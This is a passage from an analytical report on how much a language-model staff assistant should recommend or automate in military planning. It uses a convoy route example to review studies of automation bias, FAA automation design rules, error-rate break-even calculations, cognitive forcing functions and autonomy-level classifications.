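Professionals were more vulnerable to a recommendation when it came before they had formed a view. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 32 airline pilots with software that compared airports for an emergency diversion. Eight pilots had a plain table of flight times, fuel and weather, and eight had the table with recommended airports. Another eight had continuous support, which let them study their options during normal flight and highlighted possible problems in red. The last eight had both recommendations and continuous support. None of the software used a language model.

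In the third scenario, Hamburg airport closed an hour before landing, and the software recommended Hanover without accounting for the many other flights that would also divert there. Zhang and colleagues had told the pilots that the software used only what was in the table, which did not include traffic. Six of the eight pilots with recommendations still chose Hanover without thinking about traffic, as did four of eight with continuous support, three of eight with both, and one of eight with the plain table. Only the difference between recommendations and the plain table was statistically significant.

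The recommendations saved no time in that scenario. In an earlier scenario with an engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds faster than those with the plain table, but continuous support saved about 99 seconds. Pilots spent some of the time the recommendations saved on checking them.

Continuous support also steered pilots' choices, even though it never recommended an airport in words. The software highlighted Berlin's slightly wet runways in red. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the same information in a few words or did not mention it, but many who saw the highlight found it hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe. One said it had made him look at Hanover. An assistant could steer a choice in the same way by opening its summary with the drone attacks on Route C.

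Trauma clinicians did better with recommendations, probably because of when the recommendations appeared. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 clinicians to decide whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each clinician worked through 12 cases: three without support, three with a display that collected vital signs and examination findings, and six with the display and recommendations. They had about two minutes per case, the length of a spoken report plus 30 seconds. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

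The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the display and recommendations as with no support. With the display alone, they were 1.26 times as high, but that increase could be due to chance, as could the difference between the two kinds of support. Neither kind slowed decisions. The experiment therefore supports giving clinicians both the display and the recommendations, but it does not show what the recommendations added.

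The recommendations appeared only at the end of the spoken report, and in about a third of the decisions the clinician had already answered and moved on. A wrong recommendation appeared in time for 71 decisions. Clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only two of these, and in six more, a clinician who had not yet answered chose the wrong answer. The captain is more like the pilots who received recommendations than like these clinicians, because her assistant can name a route before she has read the second report.

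### Analysis that contains a recommendation

In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested 162 people who reported medical training or experience on questions from the American medical licensing exam. Participants answered each question, read an "AI analysis" from one of eight models, and could then change their answer. The prompt told the model to recommend treatment decisions, so the study measures the effect of a recommendation with reasons, although the label "AI analysis" suggests analysis alone.

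Participants' accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 percent. Among those whose first answer was wrong, 36.4 percent switched to the right one when the model was right, and 17.4 percent did so when the model was wrong. Among those whose first answer was right, 10.3 percent switched to a wrong one when the model was wrong, and 5.6 percent did so when the model was right. The study does not report how long the decisions took.

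Some people therefore reacted to parts of the text other than the model's conclusion. One participant gave up a correct answer about cervical cancer after reading a phrase about disrupted cell regulation, which seemed to fit another option. Another had correctly judged that a patient with earwax and good hearing had no problem, but changed the answer after the model mentioned possible undiagnosed hearing loss. In the convoy answer, a sentence about the bridge could similarly influence an officer without naming a route.

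Cheng and colleagues tried to separate wording from content by replacing the people with a language model. They prompted it to act as either a rational doctor or a biased one, and gave it the same facts as worded by different models. With wording from the four strongest models, the two simulated doctors differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. When these models chose the facts themselves, the rational doctor was 1.4 to 3.0 points more accurate. In this simulation, the choice of facts seems to have mattered more than the wording, but a model told to act biased is a poor substitute for an officer.

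Summaries create the same problem in information automation. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) notes that a model can alter, omit or add information when it summarizes, and compares the framing of summaries with that of their sources. For a proper analysis-only condition, researchers would need to make such a check before the experiment began. They could show the summary to a separate group, ask which option it favors, and rewrite it until the group had no consistent answer. This might be impossible in the convoy case, since even an accurate summary of the reports favors Route B.

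### Machines that propose courses of action

The Air Force has tested planning software against human staffs in a series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The published accounts describe the tools as AI algorithms and AI systems, not language models, so the results may not apply to a staff assistant built on one. In DASH-2, according to Breaking Defense (2025), people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans for attacking a set of targets, and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Some of the software's plans would not have worked.

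DASH-3 had better results. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of the plans that people made in about 19 minutes. These figures compare the best machine with typical human performance. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes the program's director, who said his team saw no hallucinations (made-up facts in a model's output). The article contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors.

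These experiments compare machines with people. To test the boundary, they would have to compare officers who receive finished plans with officers who receive only an assessment. The published figures also don't show whether officers recognized the bad plans, which matters more as the lists get longer. In DASH-2, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. That is about 300 per problem. If 97 percent were viable, an officer would still have about nine bad plans to find.

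COA-GPT, which soldiers tried in July 2026, would suit the missing comparison better. The Army Research Laboratory designed it so that researchers can swap components without rebuilding the system. They could give one staff a version that stops after the assessment and another a version that also proposes a plan.

### From producing work to checking it

A person who gets a finished plan spends less time planning and more time judging the result. Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, call this the production-to-evaluation shift. Their title refers to the "ironies of automation," a 1983 argument that more advanced automation can make the human operator more important. They compare decades of research on automation with early studies of generative AI, mostly in programming. One programmer in those studies said that using a coding assistant felt like proofreading.

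Checking work can be harder than producing it because the checker did not go through the steps. Programmers told researchers that they understood generated code less well than code they had written, and had less sense of where an error might be. In one experiment, people using GitHub Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often than people using ordinary autocomplete, and those who finished were no faster. The assistants were early ones, so the lost productivity is weak evidence about current models, but unfamiliar work can be hard to check even when the model is good.

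The amount of output also changes how people check it. Programmers facing many code suggestions scanned them for familiar keywords and structures. Simkute and colleagues mention a similar problem among stock traders whose job changed from making trades to monitoring them. The traders could not follow every trade as it happened, so they watched at a more general level and missed more. An officer with twenty draft orders might check that each has a start time and a list of checkpoints without checking whether the road is open.

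A chat answer also removes work that helps a person check it. *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026) had people do the same tasks with a chatbot and with a graphical display. Participants said the chatbot spared them the steps of finding, filtering and comparing information. One said of asking it a question, "you don't even need to think about it." This convenience disappeared when people had to keep rephrasing their questions. The captain, though, would have come across the line about flooding by finding and filtering the reports.

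*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* is a rare study of how well clinicians check a language model's recommendations in real work. It examined 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used a model in 2024. Physicians who reviewed the records found harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations reached the final record, so the clinicians' checking stopped fewer than half. In 118 other visits, none of the risks in the clinician's original notes remained in the final record. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether clinicians would have caught more errors if the model had only summarized the case.

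Experience helps people catch errors, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but the radiologists are better evidence about professionals, because Benk and Miller's participants were lay people who differed in how much they knew about the puzzles.

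The same review found no study that directly tested whether a language model's fluent writing makes automation bias worse. Such a test would give two groups of radiologists the same wrong category, showing one group only the label and the other a paragraph that states it confidently.

### When the model also does the job

Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, compared two Perplexity products, a conversational assistant called Search and an agent called Computer. They looked for users who had typed nearly identical opening requests into both, and treated each pair of requests as the same task.

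On average, Computer worked alone for 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds. Computer's users sent more follow-up messages asking it to check or extend the work, and their messages showed dissatisfaction 55 percent less often. The estimated time to finish a task was 269 minutes for a person using Search and 36 minutes for a person using Computer.

The time saving is less certain than it looks, because nobody timed the people. According to Yang's newsletter post on the study, the researchers estimated how long a person would take for each step that the agent performed, and assumed ten minutes of human oversight. Adding those ten minutes to the agent's measured 26 gives the total of 36. Still, oversight would have to take about four hours to cancel the saving.

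The quality measure has a similar weakness. The researchers judged dissatisfaction by the tone of the user's next message, so a user who missed an error would count as satisfied. Users also chose when to use each product, and some may have turned to the agent after the assistant disappointed them. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* notes that Perplexity supplied the data and employs three of the study's four authors.

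The records of pauses and stops are more useful for a headquarters. Computer paused for the user in 38 percent of sessions, most often to ask for approval, while Search paused in 0.8 percent. Users stopped Computer in 3.7 percent of sessions and Search in 3.4 percent, even though Computer ran for far longer. Yang takes this as a sign that users largely trust the agent to finish, but it could also mean that few runs needed stopping or that users were not watching. At level 6 of the ten-level scale, where a movement order goes out unless the captain objects, a low rate of stops is reassuring only if few runs needed stopping or the agent deserved the trust.

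People also gave the agent different work. About 23 percent of requests to Computer included an activity that Search users never attempted, and Computer users more often took on work outside their main occupation. Yang suggests that agents let people take on tasks that are hard to do but relatively easy to check. The convoy answer includes a judgment that is easy to produce but hard to check. The assistant can write in a second that the bridge will not carry loaded fuel trucks, but the captain needs an engineer to find out whether that is true.

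## Which design rules survive

Engineers turned the two taxonomies into advice about how much to automate, and few other design rules for a staff assistant have as long a record. Some of this advice applies unchanged to the convoy answer. Some applies only if the installers add a feature that older machines already had, and some depends on conditions that a chat window cannot meet.

### The procedure of 2000

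Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens gave designers a procedure along with their four stages. The designer decides which stages to automate and picks a provisional level for each. The designer then judges how these choices would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills, and adjusts the levels. After that, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action would do, which may mean starting again.

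They applied the procedure to air traffic control and arrived at an upper limit on automation for each stage, so a designer may always choose less.

| Stage | Upper bound | The basic convoy assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | High, if the system proves reliable | Filters twelve reports; within the bound only if the filtering is reliable |
| Analysis | High, if the system proves reliable | Judges a bridge from a description of cracks; within the bound only if such judgments are reliable |
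| Decision | High where risk is low; otherwise no further than suggesting one option | Suggests one route, which is exactly at the bound |
| Action | High where risk is low; moderate if a risky decision is already highly automated | Leaves sending to the captain, well below the bound |

Under the limit on action, a person should help carry out any risky decision a machine makes, so that someone has a chance to stop it. The paper made an exception for emergencies in which people cannot react fast enough, such as when control rods must be lowered to shut down a nuclear reactor. The limit still applies to a convoy that leaves the next morning, because people have time to step in.

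By these bounds, the convoy answer is acceptable if the assistant is reliable, but reliability is hard to establish because it may differ from task to task. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites research suggesting that people struggle to generalize a language model's successes and failures from one domain to another.

The procedure also relies on the designer to set the levels, but in a chat window the captain changes them with every prompt. The office that runs the installation can still follow the procedure for what it controls: the documents, tools, answer templates and permissions.

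The 2014 meta-analysis led to stricter advice. If it matters how people cope when the automation stops, designers should keep them involved, at least to some extent, in choosing and carrying out actions. The paper also rejects the older rule that medium levels of automation are best, because the analysis found no level below which the benefits came without risk.

It is debatable whether the captain is "involved" when she approves Route B. She has the authority to refuse it, which satisfies the bound set in 2000. But the proposed reason for the 2014 advice is that people remember what they produce themselves, and she produced nothing. On that reasoning, the assistant should stop after its third sentence, and she should pick the route from the evidence.

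### When a recommendation pays

The 2000 paper defined risk as the probability of an error multiplied by its cost. An invented example shows how much the cost matters. Suppose a right recommendation saves the captain 10 minutes, and a wrong one costs 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours, because the convoy meets a flood, turns back and starts again on another road. If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, recommending pays only when

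(1 − e) × 10 > e × 1,200

This gives e < 10/1,210, or about 0.8 percent, so the assistant can be wrong at most about once in 121 convoys. This counts only lost time. If a wrong route could also get drivers killed, the acceptable error rate would be lower.

The calculation assumes that the captain follows every recommendation and would have avoided the error on her own. If she would have sent half of those convoys down the same flooded road anyway, the assistant causes only half the damage, and the acceptable rate roughly doubles.

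Checking changes the result too. Suppose she spends three minutes checking each recommendation and catches 80 percent of the wrong ones, after which she plans the route by hand. The average gain per convoy is then

10 × (1 − e) − 3 − 0.2 × 1,200 × e = 7 − 250e

and recommending pays as long as e is below 2.8 percent. The check uses up almost a third of the time saved but lets her work with an assistant that is wrong more than three times as often. If the check took ten minutes, there would be nothing left to gain.

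The acceptable error rate differs between parts of the same answer. If a mistake in the layout of an order wastes 30 minutes and a correct layout saves 10, automating the layout saves time on average at any error rate below 25 percent. A headquarters could reasonably let the assistant lay out every order but not recommend a road.

### The FAA standard and its editions

Aviation has the most detailed set of rules built on the taxonomies. In 2003 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a chapter on automation in its human factors design standard. The chapter contains 179 numbered rules, many with short explanations. Rules that use "shall" are requirements, and those that use "should" are recommendations.

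The current edition of the *Human Factors Design Standard* (Ahlstrom, 2016) describes itself as a reference for the agency's specialists and contractors and warns that applying it takes expert judgment. It does not bind an Army headquarters, which can use it only as a checklist written by people with long experience of automation.

*Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)* (Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz, 2021) lists the automation rules of the 2016 edition, which can be compared with those of 2003. The rules that matter most for the convoy case are nearly identical in both editions. The rule on active involvement remained a requirement but lost a phrase applying it "regardless of the level of automation being employed."

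Cardosi and colleagues also drafted a replacement chapter that would change much more. It turns the requirements for active involvement and predictable behavior into recommendations. It drops the limit on automating high-risk decisions and the requirement that automation never remove the user from command. Because the draft is a proposal, the verdicts below apply to the rules as they stood in 2003 and 2016.

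| Rule | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test in normal and failure modes | Holds | Wrong answers need testing even more than breakdowns do |
| Override, if the assistant only writes | Holds | The captain can ignore the draft |
| Override, if an agent can send orders | Holds if built in | She needs a separate permission step and a way to stop an order |
| Active involvement | Holds if built in | Pasting reports and signing an order do not make her think about roads |
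| Checkable inputs | Holds if built in | She has the reports but cannot see searches, settings or stored preferences |
| Limit on high-risk decisions | Holds if built in | Software can block sending, though not influence |
| Marking of missing data, equal prominence of sources | Holds if built in | Prose hides gaps and puts one source first |
| Data instead of commands | Holds if built in | The assistant has to stop before the recommendation |
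| Predictable behavior | Fails | A template can fix the form of an answer but not its quality |
| Brief and unambiguous responses | Fails for answers | It still works for confirming a command |
| Few questions to the user | Fails | The assistant has to ask how to weigh delay against attack |
| No decision aid for obvious choices or users without authority | Fails | Staff officers prepare decisions that others make |

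### Testing with planted errors

Both editions require developers to test automation when it works and when it fails. Engineers could list most failures of older machines in advance, such as a lost sensor or a wrong setting, but nobody can list every way a language model might misread twelve reports. The rule still holds because its purpose is to find out what users do when the machine is wrong, and a partial list of failures is enough for that.

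A headquarters could run such a test during an exercise. The organizers would plant errors, such as an invented load limit or a missing line about flooding, in some of the assistant's answers and count how many the officers caught before signing. If officers caught 40 out of 50, the catch rate would be 80 percent, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be between 67 and 89 percent. With the same three-minute check, the acceptable error rate would be between 1.7 and 4.9 percent.

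Measuring the assistant's own error rate takes longer. To be 95 percent confident that it is wrong less often than once in 121 convoys, testers would need about 360 correct recommendations in a row. They would also have to start again whenever the model changed, and the Pentagon's portal gained two new models in one day.

The FAA chapter also requires tests in a realistic setting with representative users. A test by the vendor's engineers, who know what to look for, would be weak evidence of how a captain would perform at the start of a shift. For time-critical functions, Cardosi and colleagues also suggest assuming that people in service will react more slowly than they did in the simulation. If officers in an exercise took up to four minutes to notice and cancel a bad order, a four-minute veto window at level 6 would be too short.

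### Override

According to the 2003 chapter, users should be able to override any automated veto of their actions, unless there is too little time for them to decide. This recommendation suits machines that control something, such as an aircraft's flight path. An assistant that only writes meets it easily, since the captain can delete the draft and write her own order. Even if the model refuses a request, she can do the work by hand, provided she still knows how.

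Override is harder with an agent. Once the system has sent an order, the captain can only send another to cancel it, and some drivers may already have left. The FAA chapter requires override for automation controls "when lives depend on the system," as they surely do in a convoy under threat of drone attack. To meet this requirement, the messaging software, which is outside the model, must hold each order until an authorized officer releases it. It must also have a stop command that reaches the transport company faster than an ordinary message.

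The right to override is of limited value to an officer who sees no reason to use it, and most of the other rules concern whether she will recognize a reason to override.

### Active involvement

Both editions require designers to give users an active role through relevant and meaningful tasks because, according to the 2003 chapter, nobody can stay aware of a system's state passively. The 2021 draft adds evidence from air traffic control, where controllers who only monitored traffic had lower situation awareness than those who controlled it, even though they might rate their own awareness the same. An officer's feeling that she is aware of the situation is therefore not good evidence that she is.

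The rule depends on the user having something to do between the machine's actions. The captain collects the reports, pastes them in, writes the prompt and reads the reply, but none of this requires her to compare the three routes. She could do all of it well and still be unable to explain why Route C is worse than Route B.

One remedy is to have the captain record her own choice before the assistant shows its recommendation. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts people who would otherwise accept the advice automatically. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions versions for language models in which the user first reads, highlights or formulates something. Before seeing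 the answer, the captain could read the twelve reports, mark the lines that matter and write one sentence in favor of a route.

The evidence for forcing functions is encouraging but uneven. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defenses against manipulative chatbots, reports that in one-off decisions, forcing functions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. It also cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions (n = 373) in which three such measures failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that most research on overreliance has used multiple-choice questions with right and wrong answers. A draft order contains perhaps a dozen choices, and recording a route beforehand helps with only one of them.

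The remedy also conflicts with the reason for having an assistant. To choose a route carefully, she has to read the reports, which takes the ten minutes that the recommendation was supposed to save. The assistant then saves no time, but as a second opinion it can still catch her mistakes. Mica Endsley's 2017 guidelines, which Cardosi and colleagues reprint, similarly favor having the machine critique the person's plan or help explore what would happen if conditions changed.

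A quick choice takes less time, say two minutes. If a wrong recommendation wastes 1,200 minutes and the assistant is wrong 2 percent of the time, errors waste an average of 24 minutes per convoy, so the quick choice is worthwhile if it prevents at least one error in twelve. If the assistant is wrong only 0.2 percent of the time, the same step has to prevent five errors in six. As assistants improve, a headquarters will find it harder to justify forcing functions on the basis of time saved, even though officers may by then be checking less.

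### Inputs an officer can check

The 2003 chapter recommends a way to check both the setup of an automated system and the information it uses, because a failure can come from a faulty algorithm or from bad data that the algorithm processed correctly. For example, a system that warns of aircraft conflicts could fail because of either of its two radar feeds or the program that combines them. The user needs to know which, and an engineer can find out when the machine has three known parts.

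The captain can check part of her assistant's input because she pasted in the reports herself. If the software also retrieved documents, she would need to know which ones it searched and which passages it added to the prompt. The setup includes the model version, any hidden instructions from the installation, and stored preferences such as the request for short answers examined in *Remembered as Brief*. A panel beside the answer could list all of this, as long as the surrounding software, not the model, produced the list.

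Linked source passages would help most with the convoy answer. If the captain clicked on "the bridge probably cannot carry loaded fuel trucks," she would see the patrol's description of cracks, which gives no load limit. She would then know that the assistant had inferred the claim rather than read it, and that she should call an engineer to find out whether the bridge will hold.

Several studies suggest that links to sources help only under certain conditions. Warren cites a question-answering experiment in which people overrelied less and were more confident in their own answers when responses included sources, although the responses did not explain how the sources supported them. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* notes that clickable sources also affect how much people trust the system, which is not the same as checking it. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations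 reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone.

Effort is likely to be the main obstacle to checking the model's output in a headquarters before dawn. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* suggests that people may rely on a model's output without verifying it when a task takes more time and attention than they have. A link that opens a forty-page report at page one is therefore almost useless, while one that opens the exact sentence, highlighted, makes checking easier than reading all twelve reports.

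### The limit on high-risk decisions

The section on levels of automation reprints the ten-level scale and adds a limit much like the one in the 2000 paper. Under this limit, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. The FAA credits the limit to the National Research Council, which is also the origin of the scale's best-known version.

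The rule survives well as a limit on the assistant's authority, because software can enforce the approval step, but it offers much less protection against bad advice. It allows recommendations at any level of risk, and trials with pilots and fact-checkers found that people often followed wrong ones. The break-even calculation is more useful against bad advice because it accounts for how often the assistant is wrong and how serious its errors are.

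The 2021 draft instead drops the limit and advises designers to offer a recommendation whenever they consider the decision aid at least 70 percent reliable. At 70 percent reliability, the convoy captain would gain an average of 7 minutes per convoy from correct recommendations and lose 360 to wrong ones. A recommendation that saves 10 minutes when right would save time overall only if a wrong one lost less than about 23 minutes.

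The figure makes more sense in its original setting. Cardosi and colleagues base it on research that found alerts at least 70 to 75 percent accurate were better than none, particularly under heavy workload. An alert draws a controller's attention to a possible event, and a false one may take up only a few seconds. In the same draft, Cardosi and colleagues also caution that recommendations made under high workload need to be "few and highly reliable." These passages support calculating the threshold case by case rather than using a fixed one.

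Another rule in the same section is that designers should automate a "behavioral module" completely or leave all of it to the person. A module is a set of actions that someone has practiced until it takes almost no effort, and automating only part of it brings no gain and may make performance worse. Putting an order into the Army's format may be such a module for an experienced captain. Choosing a road takes deliberate thought each time, so the rule still allows a headquarters to have the assistant supply the evidence and leave the choice to her.

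### Missing reports and prominent ones

Under the rules on information automation, a system should be able to indicate when its data are incomplete, missing, unreliable or invalid. An instrument display can do this with an empty field or a warning flag, because every value has its place on the screen. Prose has no empty fields, so in the convoy answer "no reported obstacles" could hide the lack of any report on Route B.

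The remedy is a fixed table above the prose, with one row for each route and a column listing the reports that mention it. Route B's row would show "none." Ordinary search software could fill in most of the table by searching the reports for place names, so the gap would be visible even if the model's prose omitted it. The captain could read the table in less than a minute. But the software cannot add a row for a route that nobody thought of, so the table works only when she has named the options.

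The FAA chapter also recommends making automated and non-automated cues equally prominent, so that people are less likely to accept the machine's conclusion automatically. In a cockpit, raw instrument readings should be as easy to see as the computer's advice. In a chat window, however, the answer fills the screen while the reports are in another window or further up the conversation.

Showing the reports beside the answer would restore some balance. The answer itself cannot give every fact equal prominence, because one has to come first. The guidance is also inconsistent. Another rule in the same chapter recommends cueing the most important information when it must be updated quickly, but Endsley advises against automatic highlighting unless it is very reliable. The airline pilots' inability to ignore a red mark on Berlin's wet runways supports Endsley's caution. For a staff assistant, a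 fixed order, such as the reports' order of arrival, is safer than letting the model decide what goes at the top.

### Data instead of commands

The FAA says decision aids should give people data for their own judgments, not commands they must carry out, and the 2021 draft keeps this rule. The convoy answer meets it in a narrow sense, since the captain does not have to obey the fifth sentence. But that sentence is a draft order in the imperative, with a start time and checkpoints, which makes it very close to a command.

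An evidence-only mode would meet the rule properly. The assistant would list what the reports contain about each route and leave out the ranking, the recommendation and the draft order. Once the captain had chosen a route, the assistant could draft the order. This would still save most of the clerical work, because the assistant can write half a page in the Army's format no matter who chose the route.

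Evidence-only mode is open to two objections. Selected evidence can imply a recommendation, as the first three sentences of the convoy answer do, and withholding part of the machine's reasoning may not help. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which partial solutions from an AI reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it further. If a headquarters allows recommendations, it should therefore show all the reasoning behind them. An evidence-only mode is worthwhile mainly for choices where one error would cancel the benefit of a hundred right answers.

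### The rules that fail

Both editions require automated systems to behave predictably, because a user who knows what normal operation looks like will recognize a malfunction more easily. A language model can give two different answers to the same prompt. Templates like those in the student war game can fix the form of the answers, but they cannot make an error look different from a correct answer. For the same reason, a language model does not meet the related requirement that failures be "unambiguously obvious to the user."

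Human staff officers are unpredictable too, but a commander can trust an engineer's estimate without foreseeing its wording, because the commander knows the engineer's training and record and can ask how confident the estimate is. A model's description of its own confidence is just more generated text. The captain can get part of the same benefit by asking the assistant the same question five times. If it picks Route B three times and Route C twice, she has a warning that it lacks a firm basis for either. But five identical answers could all contain the same mistake.

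The recommendation that responses to commands be brief and unambiguous comes from systems with few commands. When a pilot enters a new altitude, the display only needs to show that altitude. For a question about roads, brevity conflicts with clarity, because a clear answer also has to state what the reports do not cover. The rule still works for an agent's actions. After sending an order, the system should confirm in one line what it sent, to whom and when.

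The FAA chapter also recommends that decision aids ask the user for as little information as possible. This keeps them from repeatedly interrupting a busy controller. But the captain would have needed only half a minute to answer one question about how to weigh a late convoy against an attacked one, and the answer would have replaced the assistant's unstated assumption.

The system could instead show the captain its assumption and let her change it, which would interrupt her less. *AI Watchdog* mentions a study in which people could better verify and steer an AI's data analysis when the system broke the task into editable subgoals and assumptions. In the convoy case, a line above the recommendation could read "assumes that the brigade can wait until noon." If the captain knew that ammunition would run out by ten, she could correct the line and ask again.

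The rules on when to avoid decision aids fit staff work worst. They cover cases where the solution is obvious, where one option clearly dominates, and where the user is not authorized to make the decision. A controller usually has authority over the aircraft on the screen, but staff officers spend most of their time preparing decisions for a commander, so the last condition would rule out almost everything a staff assistant does.

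The condition about dominant options fails for a different reason. An officer would have to analyze the routes before she could know whether she was allowed to use the tool to analyze them. Route B, for example, seemed to dominate only because nobody had reported on it.

### What the remedies cost and how users avoid them

Each remedy takes time, and officers can bypass most of them. The times below are invented for the convoy case, based on the assumption that a recommendation saves ten minutes.

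| Remedy | Extra time per convoy | How an officer can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence-only mode | 4 minutes to weigh the evidence | Ask for a ranking or a risk score, or use another assistant |
| Linked source passages | 3 minutes to open every link | Leave the links unopened |
| Own choice recorded first | 2 minutes for a quick choice, 10 for a considered one | Type any route to unlock the answer |
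| Table of reports for each route | Less than 1 minute | Skip to the prose |
| Editable assumptions | Half a minute | Accept the default |
| Separate permission to send | A few seconds, plus any wait for an absent officer | Approve without reading |

The time estimate for an evidence-only mode is a guess, but the claim that this mode is slower than giving only a recommendation is well supported. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, people given only evidence took about two-thirds longer than people given only a recommendation.

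*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* notes that users often found the most effective forcing functions frustrating or cumbersome, and that too much disruption can add to their mental load and lower performance. An officer who has to justify every choice of road, parking area and meal time will soon type anything to get past the box. A headquarters should therefore require a justification only for the few decisions that could cause a day's delay or a death.

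Where the remedy sits in the system matters more than how clever it is. If evidence-only mode is only an instruction to the model, the captain can undo it by typing "if you had to choose, which would you take?" The installation could add a second program that screens replies for recommendations, but it would probably miss a table of risk scores that implies a recommendation by giving Route B the lowest score. *Who Does What?* observes that designers usually treat friction as an addition to the interface and not as part of how the person and the model make the decision together. Users can easily learn to click through friction that is added this way.

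Even if no prompt could defeat the mode, an officer who disliked its restrictions could paste the same twelve reports into another of the models on GenAI.mil. The rule would have to apply to the whole portal or to the staff procedure. For example, the commander could refuse to sign a movement order unless the captain had attached a sentence in her own words explaining the choice of road. The captain could ask a model to write that sentence too, but she would have to be ready to defend it when the commander asked about the bridge.

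## Classifications proposed in place of the old scales

A headquarters that writes rules for its assistants needs names for the kinds of assistant the rules cover, and "level 4" doesn't work well for a tool whose level changes from one prompt to the next. Researchers and regulators have proposed several replacements. Some keep levels but use them to grade the user's role or the amount of oversight. Others use two axes, or drop levels and list the ways the officer and the machine depend on each other.

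The same four questions apply to each proposed classification. Would two people put the same assistant in the same class? Does the class hold for a whole conversation? Does it predict where officers will make mistakes? Can a designer use it to decide what to build?

### The user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user. It names each of its five levels after the user's role.

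| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user can control | In the convoy case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps on request and leaves the planning to the user | The whole workflow | The captain compares the roads and asks for a summary or a distance when she needs one |
| 2. Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Can edit the plan and the work, or take over | The assistant lists threats while she works out march times |
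| 3. Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | Can comment, pause the agent and request changes | The assistant asks how late the convoy may arrive before it ranks the roads |
| 4. Approver | Stops only when something blocks it or before a consequential action | Can approve or refuse, and supply missing items such as passwords | The assistant writes the order and sends it once she approves |
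| 5. Observer | Plans and acts alone | Can read the logs and shut the agent down | The assistant picks a road and sends the order |

Feng and colleagues describe how one agent would handle the same request at all five levels, using the same model and tools each time. They argue that autonomy is a design choice, since even a very capable agent can stop and consult its user before each action. Morris and colleagues published an earlier scale in 2023 that graded the AI's role, from tool to agent, rather than the user's. The two are easy to confuse because "consultant" refers to the AI in the 2023 scale and to the user in the later one.

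Unlike the ten-level scale, the roles describe what happens while the agent is still working. At level 3, the captain would tell the assistant how to weigh a late convoy against an attacked one. The old scale does not cover such guidance because it grades only how the computer presents and carries out the options.

For the basic convoy answer, though, a coder could defend three different roles for the captain, depending on which part of the exchange the coder looked at. She is an operator because the assistant did nothing until she typed a prompt. She is an approver because it chose the road and left her to accept or refuse. She was only an observer for the few seconds it took to write the answer, and Feng and colleagues' example of level 5 is an agent that turns one request into a finished report.

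Permission to act is easier to code, but the roles divide it more coarsely than the old scale does. An agent that sends the order unless the captain cancels it within ten minutes fits neither of the top two levels, approver and observer, because an approver has to agree first and an observer can only shut down the whole agent.

The user may not know which role she has, either. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which people using agents were unsure of their own role. Some misunderstood when they had to take over, and hesitated to send prompts because they could not tell how much the agent would do. An officer who believes she is operating a tool may not check its work as carefully as an approver should.

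### Certificates and risk tiers

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and a change to any of these could invalidate it. If the headquarters connected the captain's assistant to its messaging system, the developer would have to renew the certificate. An upper limit also suits a chat assistant better than a single rating does, because the assistant can drop to a lower level mid-conversation and still be within the limit.

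The test Feng and colleagues propose for setting an agent's level is less convincing. The tester first runs the agent without help, then adds approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent passes a chosen threshold. Suppose the threshold is 90 percent of convoy orders correct. The agent gets 84 percent right alone and 92 percent with an officer approving or refusing its choices, so it rates as level 4. A newer model gets 91 percent right alone and rates as level 5, although nobody has changed what it may do. The test therefore mixes autonomy with capability, which Feng and colleagues set out to separate. They present the test as an early idea.

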